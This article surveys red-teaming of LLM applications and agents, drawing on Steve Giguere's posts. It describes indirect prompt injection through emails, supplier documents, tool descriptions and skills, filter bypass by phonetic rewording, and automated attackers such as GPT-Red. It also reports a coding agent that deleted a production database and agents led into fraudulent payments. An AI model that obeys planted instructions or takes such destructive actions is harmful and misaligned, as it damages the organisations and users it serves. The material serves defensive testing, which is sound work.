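# Steve Giguere on red-teaming applications built on large language models

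## Steve Giguere's work and the sources for his views

Steve Giguere is an application-security specialist and the Principal AI Security Advocate at Check Point Software, a large seller of security products. He held the same title at Lakera, a smaller maker of security tools for AI systems, which Check Point acquired. He focuses on the security of software that companies build on large language models (LLMs). He considers this work part of application security, the established discipline of finding and fixing weaknesses in software. He also expects red teaming (testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with the owner's permission) to become continuous and automated.

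### LLM applications and why text can attack them

An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model and uses the reply. The term includes the prompts, the data sources and any tools the software can operate. David Haber, then Lakera's chief executive, described the usual business case to Fortune (2024), in which a company builds a customer-service chatbot or a research assistant on an off-the-shelf model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and gives it access to the company's sensitive data. Brijesh Ammanath, hosting the episode *Sourabh Satish on Prompt Injection* (2025) of SE Radio, a podcast for software engineers, opened by asking whether the risk lies with organisations that build on a model, and hardly at all with a person who asks ChatGPT for a picture.

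Suppose a company runs an assistant that summarises incoming email. For each email, the software combines the developers' instructions and the email into one text, with the instructions first. The model processes this text as a single sequence and predicts what should follow. Markers show which part came from the developers, and training teaches the model to give that part more weight, but nothing enforces this learned tendency. If the email contains a line telling the assistant to drop the summary and list the customer's past orders, the model may comply. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool's output, as it does here.

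SQL injection, a flaw in older software, looks similar. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless program passes them on as part of its own query. Programmers can dependably prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never executes the data. Language models have no separate channel for data. In Lakera's February 2026 post *Risk Evolution*, Giguere writes of agents, "There is no reliable separation between 'data' and 'instruction'". An agent is an LLM application that chooses and carries out actions through tools, often with stored memory, so an instruction hidden in an email can lead it to make a payment or delete a file. *Agentic AI Evolution and the Security Claw*, published by ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, concludes that an attacker doesn't need a software bug, only a way to plant text in something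 the agent reads.

A red team testing the email assistant would write hostile emails, send them and record which ones worked. Many companies do this once, before release. DevSecOps builds security checks into writing, testing and releasing software, so that every change a developer submits triggers automatic scans, and a failed scan can block the release. The case for combining the two is that an LLM application changes whenever somebody edits a prompt, swaps the model or connects a new tool, and any of those changes can make it fail a test it passed before.

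### From aerospace to AI security

Giguere worked in engineering and then security before he turned to AI. According to *Stephen Giguere*, a biography published by the security-training organisation SANS, he worked on quality, safety and efficiency in aerospace, telecoms and the automotive industry, then spent ten years securing software "from code to cloud". He is a Certified Kubernetes Security Specialist (Kubernetes is a system for running software across many machines). When the biography was written, he was a Developer Advocate for Prisma Cloud, Palo Alto Networks' cloud-security product.

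A developer advocate explains a vendor's field and products to the engineers who might use them. Giguere has held some version of that job ever since, which affects how to read his posts. He writes them to explain and persuade, and the experiments he mentions were done by other people.

Steve Giguere co-hosts the DevSecOps podcast DSO Overflow. His profile there, *Steve Giguere*, lists him as a Cloud Native Solution Architect who helps large companies build security into their development pipelines. In it, he calls security "a never ending journey" because good practice changes as fast as the technology does. His later case for continuous red teaming applies much the same idea to applications built on large language models.

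AbeBooks' biography *Stephen Giguere* lists him as an author of *Cloud Native Application Protection Platforms*, an O'Reilly book on products that combine several kinds of cloud-security checks. It gives his job as Chief AI Advocate at "Stealth AI", which may be a company's name or a placeholder for one that had not yet launched. Sessionize's speaker profile *Steve Giguere* gives the same job title, locates him in Toronto and lists LLMs among his topics. None of these biographies is dated, so the order of his jobs between Prisma Cloud and Lakera is inferred from the job titles.

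The later dates are more certain. Giguere was at Lakera by July 2025. In September 2025, Check Point announced that it would buy the company, and he was still writing as a Lakera employee that November. A Check Point press release from March 2026, published by CIO&Leader as *Check Point Launches AI Defense Plane to Secure the Agentic Enterprise*, lists Lakera among the company's recent acquisitions and quotes Haber as a Check Point vice-president. By June 2026, Giguere was also appearing under Check Point's name.

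### AI security as application security

The title of Lakera's *AI Security Is Application Security* (2025) is the bluntest form of the claim. Giguere presented the talk as a webinar on 29 July 2025 and was due to repeat it the next day at Lakera's San Francisco office, for at most 25 people. The agenda covers common myths, prompt injection, data leakage, supply-chain risk and red teaming, then ends with a product demonstration. It shows little of his argument, which he set out in posts over the following seven months.

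Giguere draws most clearly on older security practice in Lakera's *What the New MCP Specification Means to You and Your Agents* (2025). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for an agent to find out which tools a server offers and then use them. In early versions, Giguere writes, the agent accepted whatever the server reported. A server that could only read a calendar one day might offer to delete databases the next, and nobody would notice unless they happened to be watching. He recommends checking the server's identity, requiring authorisation, and comparing the tools a server declared with the ones it actually provides, all of which are familiar practices in securing ordinary software. He calls the supply-chain problem a "new/old frontier", since developers have been installing other people's packages, some of them malicious, for years.

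Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* shows the same instinct. OWASP is the non-profit best known for its lists of common web-application weaknesses, and AIVSS is its severity score for agents. Giguere likes that it builds on CVSS, the score security teams already use, instead of replacing it. Huang's *Decoding the Future of AI Security* lists him among more than 100 contributors to AIVSS.

In *From Alexa Mishearing You to AI Agents Acting on It*, Giguere (2025) rejects an older security tool, the keyword filter, which blocks text containing forbidden words or patterns. Such filters worked tolerably for web forms, but they fail against a language model because the same request can be worded in endless ways. He cites a trick from the security group 0din.ai in which the attacker asks the model to go by how a word sounds, so that the forbidden spelling never appears. So "AI security is application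 security" cannot mean that all the old tools carry over.

Giguere also writes about agents. In Lakera's *OpenClaw, Skills, and the Lord of the Flies Problem*, a February 2026 post about an open agent platform, he writes, "A traditional chatbot creates informational risk. An agent creates operational risk." In the other Lakera post of that month, he traces how an attack on an agent spreads. The example most relevant to application security is a hijacked finance agent that uses valid credentials to pay the wrong account through the approved payment system. A control that checks only whether the caller has permission would let the payment through.

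Giguere's emphasis changed between August 2025 and February 2026. In August his first proposed defence was the semantic guardrail, a filter outside the model that judges a text's intent as well as its wording. He also mentioned limits on what agents may do, but left least privilege (giving each program only the access it needs) for a later post. By February he was writing that with autonomous agents security "is no longer about filtering inputs" but about limiting how far a compromise can spread. The later position is closer to traditional application security, and stronger, because it doesn't depend on a filter catching every attack.

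Others have reached similar conclusions. SpecterOps' *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026), from another security firm, attributes most of the risk in corporate AI systems to familiar failures in systems with broader access, while granting that some attacks are specific to AI. In SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026), Corbridge, an ethical hacker who now works on agent security, ranks least privilege first among the defences and considers guardrails useful but imperfect. Giguere was not early with the general idea either. Rob van der Veer gave a talk titled "Treat AI as software" in January 2024, which is included in the OWASP AI Exchange's collection of talks.

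The clearest disagreement came from Mateo Rojas-Carulla, Giguere's colleague at Lakera. In May 2025, two months before Giguere's webinar, he introduced a post on the company's blog with the line that AI security "isn't just cybersecurity with a twist" but "a whole new game". Both men have a point, because they are probably talking about different things. Rojas-Carulla's line fits prompt injection, which has no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection, while Giguere's fits the controls around it and the people who have to run them. Giguere's slogan is misleading about repair, though. Application-security teams are used to patching a bug and closing the ticket, but with prompt injection they can make an attack rarer or less harmful without being able to show that it is gone.

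OWASP has taken up the subject. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) attribute the new list to how quickly chatbots became agents that plan and act, within "a single year". Giguere had reported the same shift a month earlier from OWASP's Washington conference. In Lakera's *OWASP Global AppSec DC 2025* (2025), he estimates that about three quarters of the talks in the track he followed were about offensive AI work. This is one attendee's impression of one track, but it suggests that application-security people had started to treat the problem as theirs.

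### What he signed, presented and hosted

Six posts on Lakera's blog are credited to Giguere. Giguere's author page there lists only the one on voice assistants, and the source for the other five is Plushcap, a site that indexes company blogs. Plushcap's dates are not always publication dates. It dates the AIVSS post 14 November 2025, but it gives the same date to a Lakera notice about a 2021 award, so that is evidently the day it indexed the pages. The MCP post must be older than its listed date of 28 November, since Giguere describes a 25 November release as still to come. Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026) also appears to list the older voice-assistant post again, under 18 June 2026.

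Giguere's own dated statements on language models begin in July 2025. He says he warned about misheard voice commands in 2019, before LLM applications existed in their present form. The only source for 2024 is the podcast DSO Overflow, where the guests do most of the talking. He is among the hosts of its episode with Darren Richardson on connected devices and AI in DevSecOps. He is also credited on the episode with John Boero on the risks of LLMs, but the episode notes from Wilson and Giguere show that his co-hosts, Jessica Cregg and Glenn Wilson, did that interview. He did co-host a later conversation with Corbridge about agents, which the podcast's running order places after 14 November 2025.

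Giguere hosted all five webinars in Check Point's *READY OR NOT* (2026), and his colleagues were the speakers. Three were from product management, one was a solutions architect, and Rojas-Carulla, by then head of research for AI agent security, spoke in the last session. The difference between host and speaker matters most for the 25 June session, which Check Point advertised as a walk through scoping a system, simulating attacks and building a continuous red-teaming workflow. Its speaker was Matt Fiedler, a senior product manager. Lakera's *Introducing a 5-Session Webinar Series on AI Security Readiness*, which promises recordings of every session, is company text with no named author.

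| Date | Item | Format | Giguere's role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | DSO Overflow with Richardson | Podcast | Credited as a host |
| 2024 | DSO Overflow with Boero | Podcast | Credited as a host, did not interview |
| 29 July 2025 | Lakera talk on application security | Webinar | Speaker |
| 30 July 2025 | Lakera talk, San Francisco | In-person session | Speaker |
| 6 August 2025 | Giguere on voice assistants and keyword filters | Blog post | Author |
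| By 14 November 2025 | Lakera post on AIVSS | Blog post | Author |
| November 2025 | Lakera post on the OWASP conference | Blog post | Author |
| November 2025 | Lakera post on MCP | Blog post | Author |
| After 14 November 2025 | DSO Overflow with Corbridge | Podcast | Co-host |
| February 2026 | Lakera post on OpenClaw | Blog post | Author |
| February 2026 | Lakera post on agent breaches | Blog post | Author |
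| June to August 2026 | Check Point series | Five webinars | Host |

Giguere works for a company that sells what he recommends. Lakera's products include Guard, a guardrail, and Red, a red-teaming offering, and Check Point's March 2026 launch added an AI Red Teaming module in limited release. In his conference post, he forecasts "continuous and automated AI red teaming" and then says the week's events support the direction of Lakera's work, naming Guard and Red. The forecast may still be right, but his commercial interest is a reason to look for support from people who don't sell these products. In his signed posts, he writes at length about what can go wrong in an agent, and therefore what to test, but says very little about how to run a testing programme, including who should do it, how often, and which results should stop a release.

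## What to test in an LLM application or agent

Giguere's signed posts describe enough specific failures to build a test plan, though they don't contain one. The earliest relevant post, from August 2025, is about misheard voice commands.

### Misheard commands and keyword filters

Giguere starts with a 2018 finding about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Researchers showed that an attacker could publish an Alexa add-on whose name sounded like a bank's, so a customer who asked for the bank got the attacker's program instead. Alexa didn't ask the customer to confirm. Giguere worries that an agent taking spoken commands might approve a payment or delete an account because it misheard one word. He connects this to 0din.ai's trick for getting past keyword filters. He acknowledges that the trick used text, and extending it to speech is his own extrapolation.

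A red team tests a keyword filter by rewording the same request, since a model can interpret synonyms, metaphors and misspellings that no keyword list contains. It should also test the filter with harmless messages that contain alarming words, because staff will soon switch off a filter that keeps blocking such messages.

Filtering by topic has a similar weakness. For *Securing AI agents* (2026), the consulting firm Milliman built a fictional travel assistant for Cornwall and told it to discuss only travel. The assistant refused to give a recipe for boeuf bourguignon, but supplied the whole recipe when the same request was included in a question about a hotel booking.

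Giguere proposes four defences but gives each only a line and reports no test results, so the tests have to be worked out from how the defences work. The first is a filter that judges intent, usually a second model that classifies each message. Milliman tested a commercial filter from DeepKeep, the security company that had attacked the travel assistant, by placing it where users' messages come in. The filter blocked 94% of attacks and wrongly blocked 4% of legitimate requests, though Milliman doesn't give the number of attacks. Even taking these figures at face value, a 6% miss rate is high when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 71% chance of getting at least one of 20 attempts through (1 − 0.94²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since similar wordings tend to fail together, but an attacker also learns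 from each refusal.

He next proposes cross-checking the voice, the transcript and the context. Suppose a customer has been discussing a £15 refund and the transcript of the next command shows £50. The application passes if it asks which amount the customer meant instead of paying £50.

Giguere also recommends fuzzing the speech recogniser, which means feeding it large numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. Here, an AI trained on misleading pronunciations would produce the inputs. Fuzzing is a test rather than a defence, since somebody still has to fix the faults it finds. Most transcription errors are harmless, so it makes sense to record both each error and the action that followed it.

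The last proposal is to limit what an agent may do when confidence in its input is low. Speech recognisers commonly attach a confidence score to a transcript, and an application could let a low-scoring command read a balance but not move money. A tester would add noise to the recordings and check that the agent's permissions shrink as the score falls. The score only estimates whether the words were transcribed correctly, so a malicious command in a clear voice would score well. This limit therefore protects against mistakes much better than against attackers.

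### The four phases

In his February 2026 post for Lakera, Giguere reads the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025), published two months earlier, as a description of one breach in four phases. First, an attacker changes the agent's goal. Second, the agent uses its access to act on the new goal. Third, other agents pick up the result. Fourth, their automated decisions reinforce one another until the breach is very hard to contain.

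He names seven of the ten entries in his account of the phases. The descriptions below follow *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders.

| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | Giguere's phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent goal hijack | Planted text redirects the agent's aim | Compromised intent |
| Memory and context poisoning | False stored information steers later tasks | Compromised intent |
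| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Conversion into action |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with more access than it should have | Conversion into action |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages | Spread between agents |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agent loads a malicious tool, prompt or partner agent | Spread between agents |
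| Cascading failures | One fault multiplies across connected agents | Loss of containment |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | None named |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because the agent sounds sure | None named |
| Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts independently | None named |

### A finance agent tested through all four phases

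Giguere's example of conversion into action is a hijacked finance agent that pays the wrong account because its memory lists that account as "validated". He doesn't say how to test for this. To extend his example, suppose a company wants to test such an agent before release.

The company sets up a separate copy of the system. The finance agent in this copy reads supplier documents, keeps a memory and calls a fake payments service that records every request but moves no money. A second agent maintains the supplier records, and a third schedules regular payments. The tester writes a supplier document containing an instruction to treat a new bank account as already verified. The account number appears nowhere else, so the tester can search for it in every log and database.

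**Compromised intent.** Before planting an instruction in a document, the tester runs the agent on the document without it, to see what the agent would have done anyway. *OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026) uses this kind of comparison in a workshop on OWASP's practice system, where six agents handle vendors and invoices. Participants submit a plainly described invoice, which the agent rejects. They then submit an invoice for the same amount from the same vendor, this time with persuasive text, and the agent approves it.

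Once the document is planted, the tester reads the agent's plan and memory. Checking the activity log isn't enough because, as Giguere points out, it looks normal at this stage. The agent fails if its memory now lists the new account as verified, even if no payment follows. The tester should also open a new session as a different employee and ask for the supplier's bank details. In Milliman's exercise, a hotel owner edited the hotel's own database record to include a false notice that its competitors had lost their licences. The assistant repeated this as fact to a later user who had only asked which hotels were available.

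**Conversion into action.** This test uses the account planted earlier. An employee asks the agent to pay the month's invoices, and the tester checks the account and amount that reach the payments service and whose credentials the agent used. The system fails if the service accepts a payment to the planted account. If the agent requests that payment but a separate check against the supplier records refuses it, the agent has failed but the system has not, and the tester should record both results. FinBot's closing exercise adds a check at this point that inspects the tool's name and the details of each call before the call goes through.

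A human approver may not catch an agent's error. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a poisoned memory entry influences an agent's assessment of a supplier payment. The agent tells a finance operator that the payment has met the policy requirements, and the operator approves it, although it is fraudulent. Testers should therefore check what the approver's screen shows. If it shows only the agent's summary, the approver cannot catch the error. Showing the account on file next to the requested one would make the error obvious.

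**Spread between agents.** The tester now writes the false entry directly into the finance agent's memory, so this part of the test can run even if the agent resisted the document. The finance agent then does a routine task that includes sending supplier details to the agent that maintains the records. The system fails if the records agent stores the planted account merely because the finance agent supplied it. It also fails if the records agent uses its greater access to do something the finance agent could not do alone. Giguere lists this second failure among the ways a compromise spreads. The tester can also plant a message forged to look as if it came from the finance agent. Sotiropoulos describes an attacker who registers a fake agent under a copied description, after which the other agents send it their coordination messages.

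**Loss of containment.** In the final phase, the tester queues several weeks of invoices and lets all three agents run while the operations team tries to notice the problem and stop it. The team can watch for Giguere's warning signs, such as identical actions across several services within seconds, or agents treating one another's output as confirmed. He also writes that by this time the original document is "often irrelevant", which the tester can easily check by deleting it. If payments to the planted account continue, copies have survived in the memory or the supplier records, and the system has failed. It has also failed if scheduled payments keep running after the stop command. The tester should count the bad payments made before the stop and the places where the account number remains afterwards, to gauge how much cleanup a real attack would need.

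### Skills

Attackers can reach an agent through the documents it reads and, as Giguere's OpenClaw post for Lakera adds, through the "skills" that people install. A skill is a package of instructions, scripts, configuration steps and permissions for doing a particular job. Giguere considers skills more dangerous than MCP, which covers how an agent communicates with a tool, while a skill covers what the agent should do with it. He writes that users install whatever is popular and rarely read it, so a harmful skill can spread because people want it.

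A tester can treat a skill like any other software from a stranger, but scanning its scripts for malware isn't enough, because the harmful part may be a sentence of ordinary English in the instructions. For the finance agent, the tester could write a skill for registering new suppliers that leaves out the bank-account check. The tester then installs it in the test copy and compares the skill's description with the files, tools and network addresses the agent uses. The agent fails the test if it skips the check or if installing the skill gives it access that nobody approved. An update can change the instructions, so each new version needs the same test.

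The post has no figures on how common malicious skills are. It says an internal Lakera hackathon explored how quickly everyday tools could spread failures through agents, and that the answer was "much faster than anyone expects", but it includes no measurements. FinBot has a more concrete demonstration, which uses a tool instead of a skill. In one exercise, participants edit the description of an email tool. An administrator then asks the agent to send vendors a harmless notice, and the agent also sends the vendors' tax numbers and bank details to an outside address.

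### Breaches that begin elsewhere

Giguere writes in the February post that "every agentic breach begins the same way", with attackers who "start by changing what the agent believes." This sequence is his own interpretation, although he presents it as the real insight of OWASP's list. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues launched the list, they paired most of its ten risks with a separate incident and described no order between them. Sotiropoulos's slides do group the entries, but by type of deployment, so an assistant built into office software has different main risks from a network of agents owned by several companies.

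Some of the slides' examples involve no attacker. In one, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents shut down parts of the network in response. In another, a coding agent at the software company Replit invents a maintenance task and deletes the production database. Snyk's training page *Cascading Failures* likewise defines that entry by how a fault spreads, regardless of its origin. Giguere could fairly answer that he was writing about breaches, which don't include accidents.

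That answer doesn't cover an example in his own post, a backdoored email tool that secretly copies an organisation's messages to attackers. This attack can work without changing the agent's beliefs, because the agent sends the right message to the right person and the tool makes the extra copy. If wrongly believing the tool was safe counted as a changed belief, almost any breach of any system would involve one, and the claim would mean very little.

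*How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes an attack by the security company CodeWall, which also wrote the account. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall's autonomous agent attacked Lilli, the consulting firm's internal AI platform. It found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of these saved users' searches to a database. The software handled the search values safely but pasted the names of the data fields straight into the database command, which allowed SQL injection. The agent refined its attack over 15 attempts by reading the error messages. Within two hours, according to CodeWall, it could read and change the whole production database, which held 46.5 million chat messages. McKinsey closed the open endpoints on 2 March, the day after CodeWall reported them.

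Most of the details come from CodeWall, a company that sells this kind of testing. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall didn't publish the exact attack, so outsiders can't confirm every number. D'Angelo also reports McKinsey's reply that an outside investigation found no evidence that anyone accessed client data. Some retellings go further than CodeWall's account. Milliman writes that the agent extracted all 46.5 million messages and the credentials of 57,000 users. CodeWall claimed access to the messages and to 57,000 user accounts, and said it had looked at only as much as it needed to confirm the flaws.

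Nobody disputes that the attack began with an ordinary break-in, without persuading a model of anything. An outside security director quoted by The Stack blamed "Classic AppSec failures that just happened to reach an AI system." Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that govern its answers, were stored in the same database. CodeWall didn't alter them, but an attacker could have done so with a single command. That would reverse Giguere's order, with the ordinary break-in first and the change to what the AI "believes" last. The same flaw behind a payments agent would let an attacker rewrite the agent's instructions without planting a document. It is therefore a weak defense of the four phases to say that Lilli is mainly a chat and search system and this wasn't an agentic breach.

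Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a case in between. The researchers found that their bank's AI chatbot was open to cross-site scripting, an old web flaw in which a page runs an attacker's code in the victim's browser. They could deliver the code in the reference line of a bank transfer. A customer who then asked the chatbot to list the month's transactions could lose control of the banking session. The attack arrived as text, as in Giguere's first phase, but a tester who watched only for changes in the chatbot's goals could easily have missed it.

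So "every" is wrong, although planted text is clearly an important attack route. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications still ranks prompt injection first and moves excessive agency (too much freedom to act) from sixth to third. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's roundup for April to June 2026 covers six cases in which ordinary inputs or delegated access led to exposure. OWASP selected those cases, so they can't show how often each one causes exposure.

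The phases are more useful for tracing how far damage can spread than for explaining how an attack starts. Giguere's most useful question for a tester is "If intent is compromised, how far can it travel?", and the answer doesn't depend on how the attacker got in. For the finance agent, this means running the later phases from several starting points: putting the false account in a supplier document, writing it straight into the database as an attacker with SQL injection would, and having a backdoored tool return it. The database version also needs the ordinary web tests that D'Angelo recommends, such as checking whether any endpoint works without a login and whether a user can open another user's records. Based on the McKinsey case, the tester can also change a line of the agent's system prompt directly in the database and wait to see whether anybody notices.

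## Human testers and automated attack tools

In his November 2025 notes for Lakera on OWASP's Washington conference, Giguere lists practical problems that people kept raising between talks, including the need for offensive testing that reflects how AI systems behave "outside controlled demos". He also predicts continuous, automated red teaming in the same post, but automation doesn't obviously meet that need. A demo usually leaves out the company's own data, permissions and staff, so running more attacks against it doesn't test how the system behaves with them. Giguere doesn't say which parts of the work people should do and which should be automated.

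His colleague at Lakera was more explicit. In *Day Zero*, Rojas-Carulla (2025) called human crowdsourcing the gold standard for red teaming but thought cost, speed and scale limited it. In March 2025 he wanted to build an automated attacker better than any human, and OpenAI announced something close to that sixteen months later.

### The steps of an automated run

In the test copy of the finance agent, which uses the fake payments service, the tester first chooses a goal that software can check, such as a payment request to the planted account. "Make the agent misbehave" is too vague to check from the logs. The tester also decides what the attacker controls, such as the text of one supplier document, and how many tries the attacker gets.

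An attacker model then writes a batch of documents. Software places each one in the test copy, asks the agent to pay the month's invoices, and records the reply and every tool call. The attacker model reads those records and writes the next batch.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) built a search of this kind in *The Attacker Moves Second*. One program stores past attempts and picks a mix of strong and random ones, a language model rewrites them, and a scorer tries the results on the target. A yes-or-no score doesn't show which failed attempts came close, so a second model grades the near misses from 1 to 10. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

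OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that learns during training as well as during a run. OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defender models, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, the old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones.

### When the score is wrong

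Testers can check the payments log to see whether the finance agent tried to pay the planted account. Determining whether it misled an employee about a supplier requires reading its reply, and testers commonly give that job to another model, called a judge.

Automated judges can be very poor at telling whether a response is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judge models with human labels on 6,642 chatbot responses to harmful requests, most of them produced by attacks. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The test was hard because it included only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. The four judges also dated from 2024. The result is still relevant because an automated attack run also ends with a set of responses that a judge has marked as successes.

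Repeating attacks makes a false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successful, a run of several hundred will probably include a reported success even if every attack failed. An attacker that learns from the score can also learn to exploit it. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker earned a high score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The team checked its successful attacks by hand for this reason.

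Judges also miss successful attacks. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, give the example of a chatbot meant to keep a database table hidden. In a single reply, it refused the request and then listed the table's contents, including the secret. A judge that looked for a refusal would have marked the chatbot as safe. *ADVERSA* (2026) warns that a judge with its own safety training may score too cautiously and undercount successful attacks.

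Adding judges helps less than their agreement suggests. *AdversaBench* (2026) uses three judges, with another model to break ties, and warns that raw agreement can mislead when nearly every verdict is the same. Two judges that each picked "success" at random 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of replies (0.95² + 0.05²). Their Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, would be zero.

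It is safer to check actions with a program and use the judge only for what has to be read. In the public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a program checked in most scenarios whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model graded whether the agent's final reply hid the action from the user. Programs make mistakes too, and human judges had to settle appeals in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran.

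### How Gandalf turns attempts into data

Gandalf, Lakera's public game, mostly avoids the problem of judging whether an attack worked. The player has to get a model to reveal a password, then type it into a box to reach the next level. The session counts as a success if the password is correct, so nobody has to interpret the conversation. Giguere writes that the game introduced many people to AI security.

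*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised version of the game that ran for about five weeks in late 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users. The software assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three settings: open-ended chat, summarising, or chat on a fixed topic. It also shuffled the order of three middle levels, each with a different defence. One blocked certain words, one used a second model to look for malicious behaviour, and one gave the main model longer instructions. Without the shuffling, whichever defence came last would have faced only the stronger players.

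When the team replayed the last prompt of each session against all three defences, only 14.5% of the attacks failed against every one, so the defences were evidently catching different attacks. The final level combined them, and between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached it got through, depending on the setting. Pfister and colleagues estimated that, with the combined defence, ending a session after three blocked prompts would have stopped 75% of the attacks that none of the defences caught individually. An automated tool that opens a new session for every attempt would never reach this limit, so a tester needs to know whether a real attacker could do the same.

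Extracting a password is a narrow task, as the team acknowledges, and skill at it is weak evidence of whether an agent would pay the wrong account. Agent Breaker, the version of the game for agents, comes closer to testing that. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) used it to build the Backbone Breaker Benchmark, which compares the models that agents run on. Most of these researchers worked at Lakera, and others were from the UK AI Security Institute.

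Each of the benchmark's ten simulated agents is a snapshot of a single model call, with everything the model would see at that moment and a place to insert the attack. In the game, 947 users produced 194,331 unique attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The team replayed the successful ones against all seven models in the game and kept the best 210. It then tested 34 models by running each agent's 21 attacks five times at each of three levels of defence, for a total of 3,150 trials per model.

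Models that reasoned before answering were generally harder to attack, except for the smallest ones. Larger models were not reliably safer. Models with private weights did better than open ones, but the makers of private models often add filters, and the open models ran without any.

The benchmark is good for choosing a model but much weaker as a test of a finished application. It tests one step at a time, so it can't show a false bank account spreading from one agent to another, and its attacks don't adapt to the model under test. The public version also leaves out the strongest attacks, to prevent misuse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average public attack scored 0.18, against 0.56 for the 210 withheld attacks. A company that runs only the public set could easily get a reassuring result because the attacks are weak.

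### Comparing people with software

Three comparisons come from outside Lakera. Mulla and colleagues, at the security company Dreadnode, analysed 400 days of play on its hacking site, Crucible. Nasr and colleagues compared their search with the entrants in a public contest. OpenAI had people and GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in its own copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran.

| Comparison | Sample | People | Software | What the percentage counts |
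| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mulla and colleagues | 1,674 users, 30 challenges | 47.6% | 69.5% | Challenges solved, counted per user |
| Nasr and colleagues | 29 scenarios | 100% together, 75% for the best individual | 69% | Scenarios broken |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 13% | 84% | Scenarios broken |

The Crucible figures partly measure persistence, since automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged 8. Users also chose whether to automate, so those who did may have been more skilled or more determined. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual sessions. Successful manual attacks were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones, but this is weak evidence that working by hand is quicker, because few people would write a script for a challenge they could solve in two minutes.

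In the Nasr comparison, by contrast, the human testers had the advantage in effort. Their 100% success rate combines the results of everyone who tried a scenario, often hundreds of people, while the automated search got one run of at most 800 queries. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and the search beat two of them. So in October 2025 a good search did about as well as a capable individual and worse than a large group.

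OpenAI's result is much more lopsided, but the company didn't report in its announcement how many attempts either side made. The 84% also isn't comparable with the rates of 0.5% to 8.5% that Dziemian and colleagues reported for 13 models. Those rates are the share of attempts that succeeded, based on about 272,000 attempts by 464 people, whereas OpenAI counted the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack. An attacker that succeeds once in 100 tries on every scenario would score 1% by Dziemian and colleagues' method and 100% by OpenAI's. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken this sort of mismatch to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

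Even so, extra attempts seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 84 and 13. GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live system, an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. People are probably no longer the best at finding prompt injections that achieve a set goal.

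Most companies can't use GPT-Red, though, because OpenAI keeps it internal. An ordinary model prompted to act as an attacker is a weaker substitute. On ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded more often than a prompted GPT-5.5. A company that buys a testing tool should therefore ask how that tool compares with human testers.

### What people add

The interview study *Summon a demon and bind it* identified manual work as one of five defining features of LLM red teaming, according to NVIDIA's summary. That description is now outdated. Microsoft's AI red team, which has tested more than 100 products, said its growing workload had "rendered fully manual testing impractical", as quoted by SANS.

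People still choose the goals, which takes knowledge of the business. In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, the attack makes an email assistant mark a message as read. This is usually harmless, but the message contained a contract deadline, and missing it would cost the user money. A program can easily check whether the agent marked the message, but somebody first has to know that the deadline matters. For the finance agent, an accounts clerk might know that small invoices skip review, which would make many small payments a better target than one large one.

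Inventing new kinds of attack is less of a human advantage than it used to be. People can be ingenious, as when a Crucible user got a secret out of a model in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a riddle game. But an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. People's remaining advantage is that they can look in places a tool wasn't set up to test. A tool set up to write supplier documents won't try the login page, although software can find flaws in such places when its owner has it test the whole system, as CodeWall did with McKinsey's.

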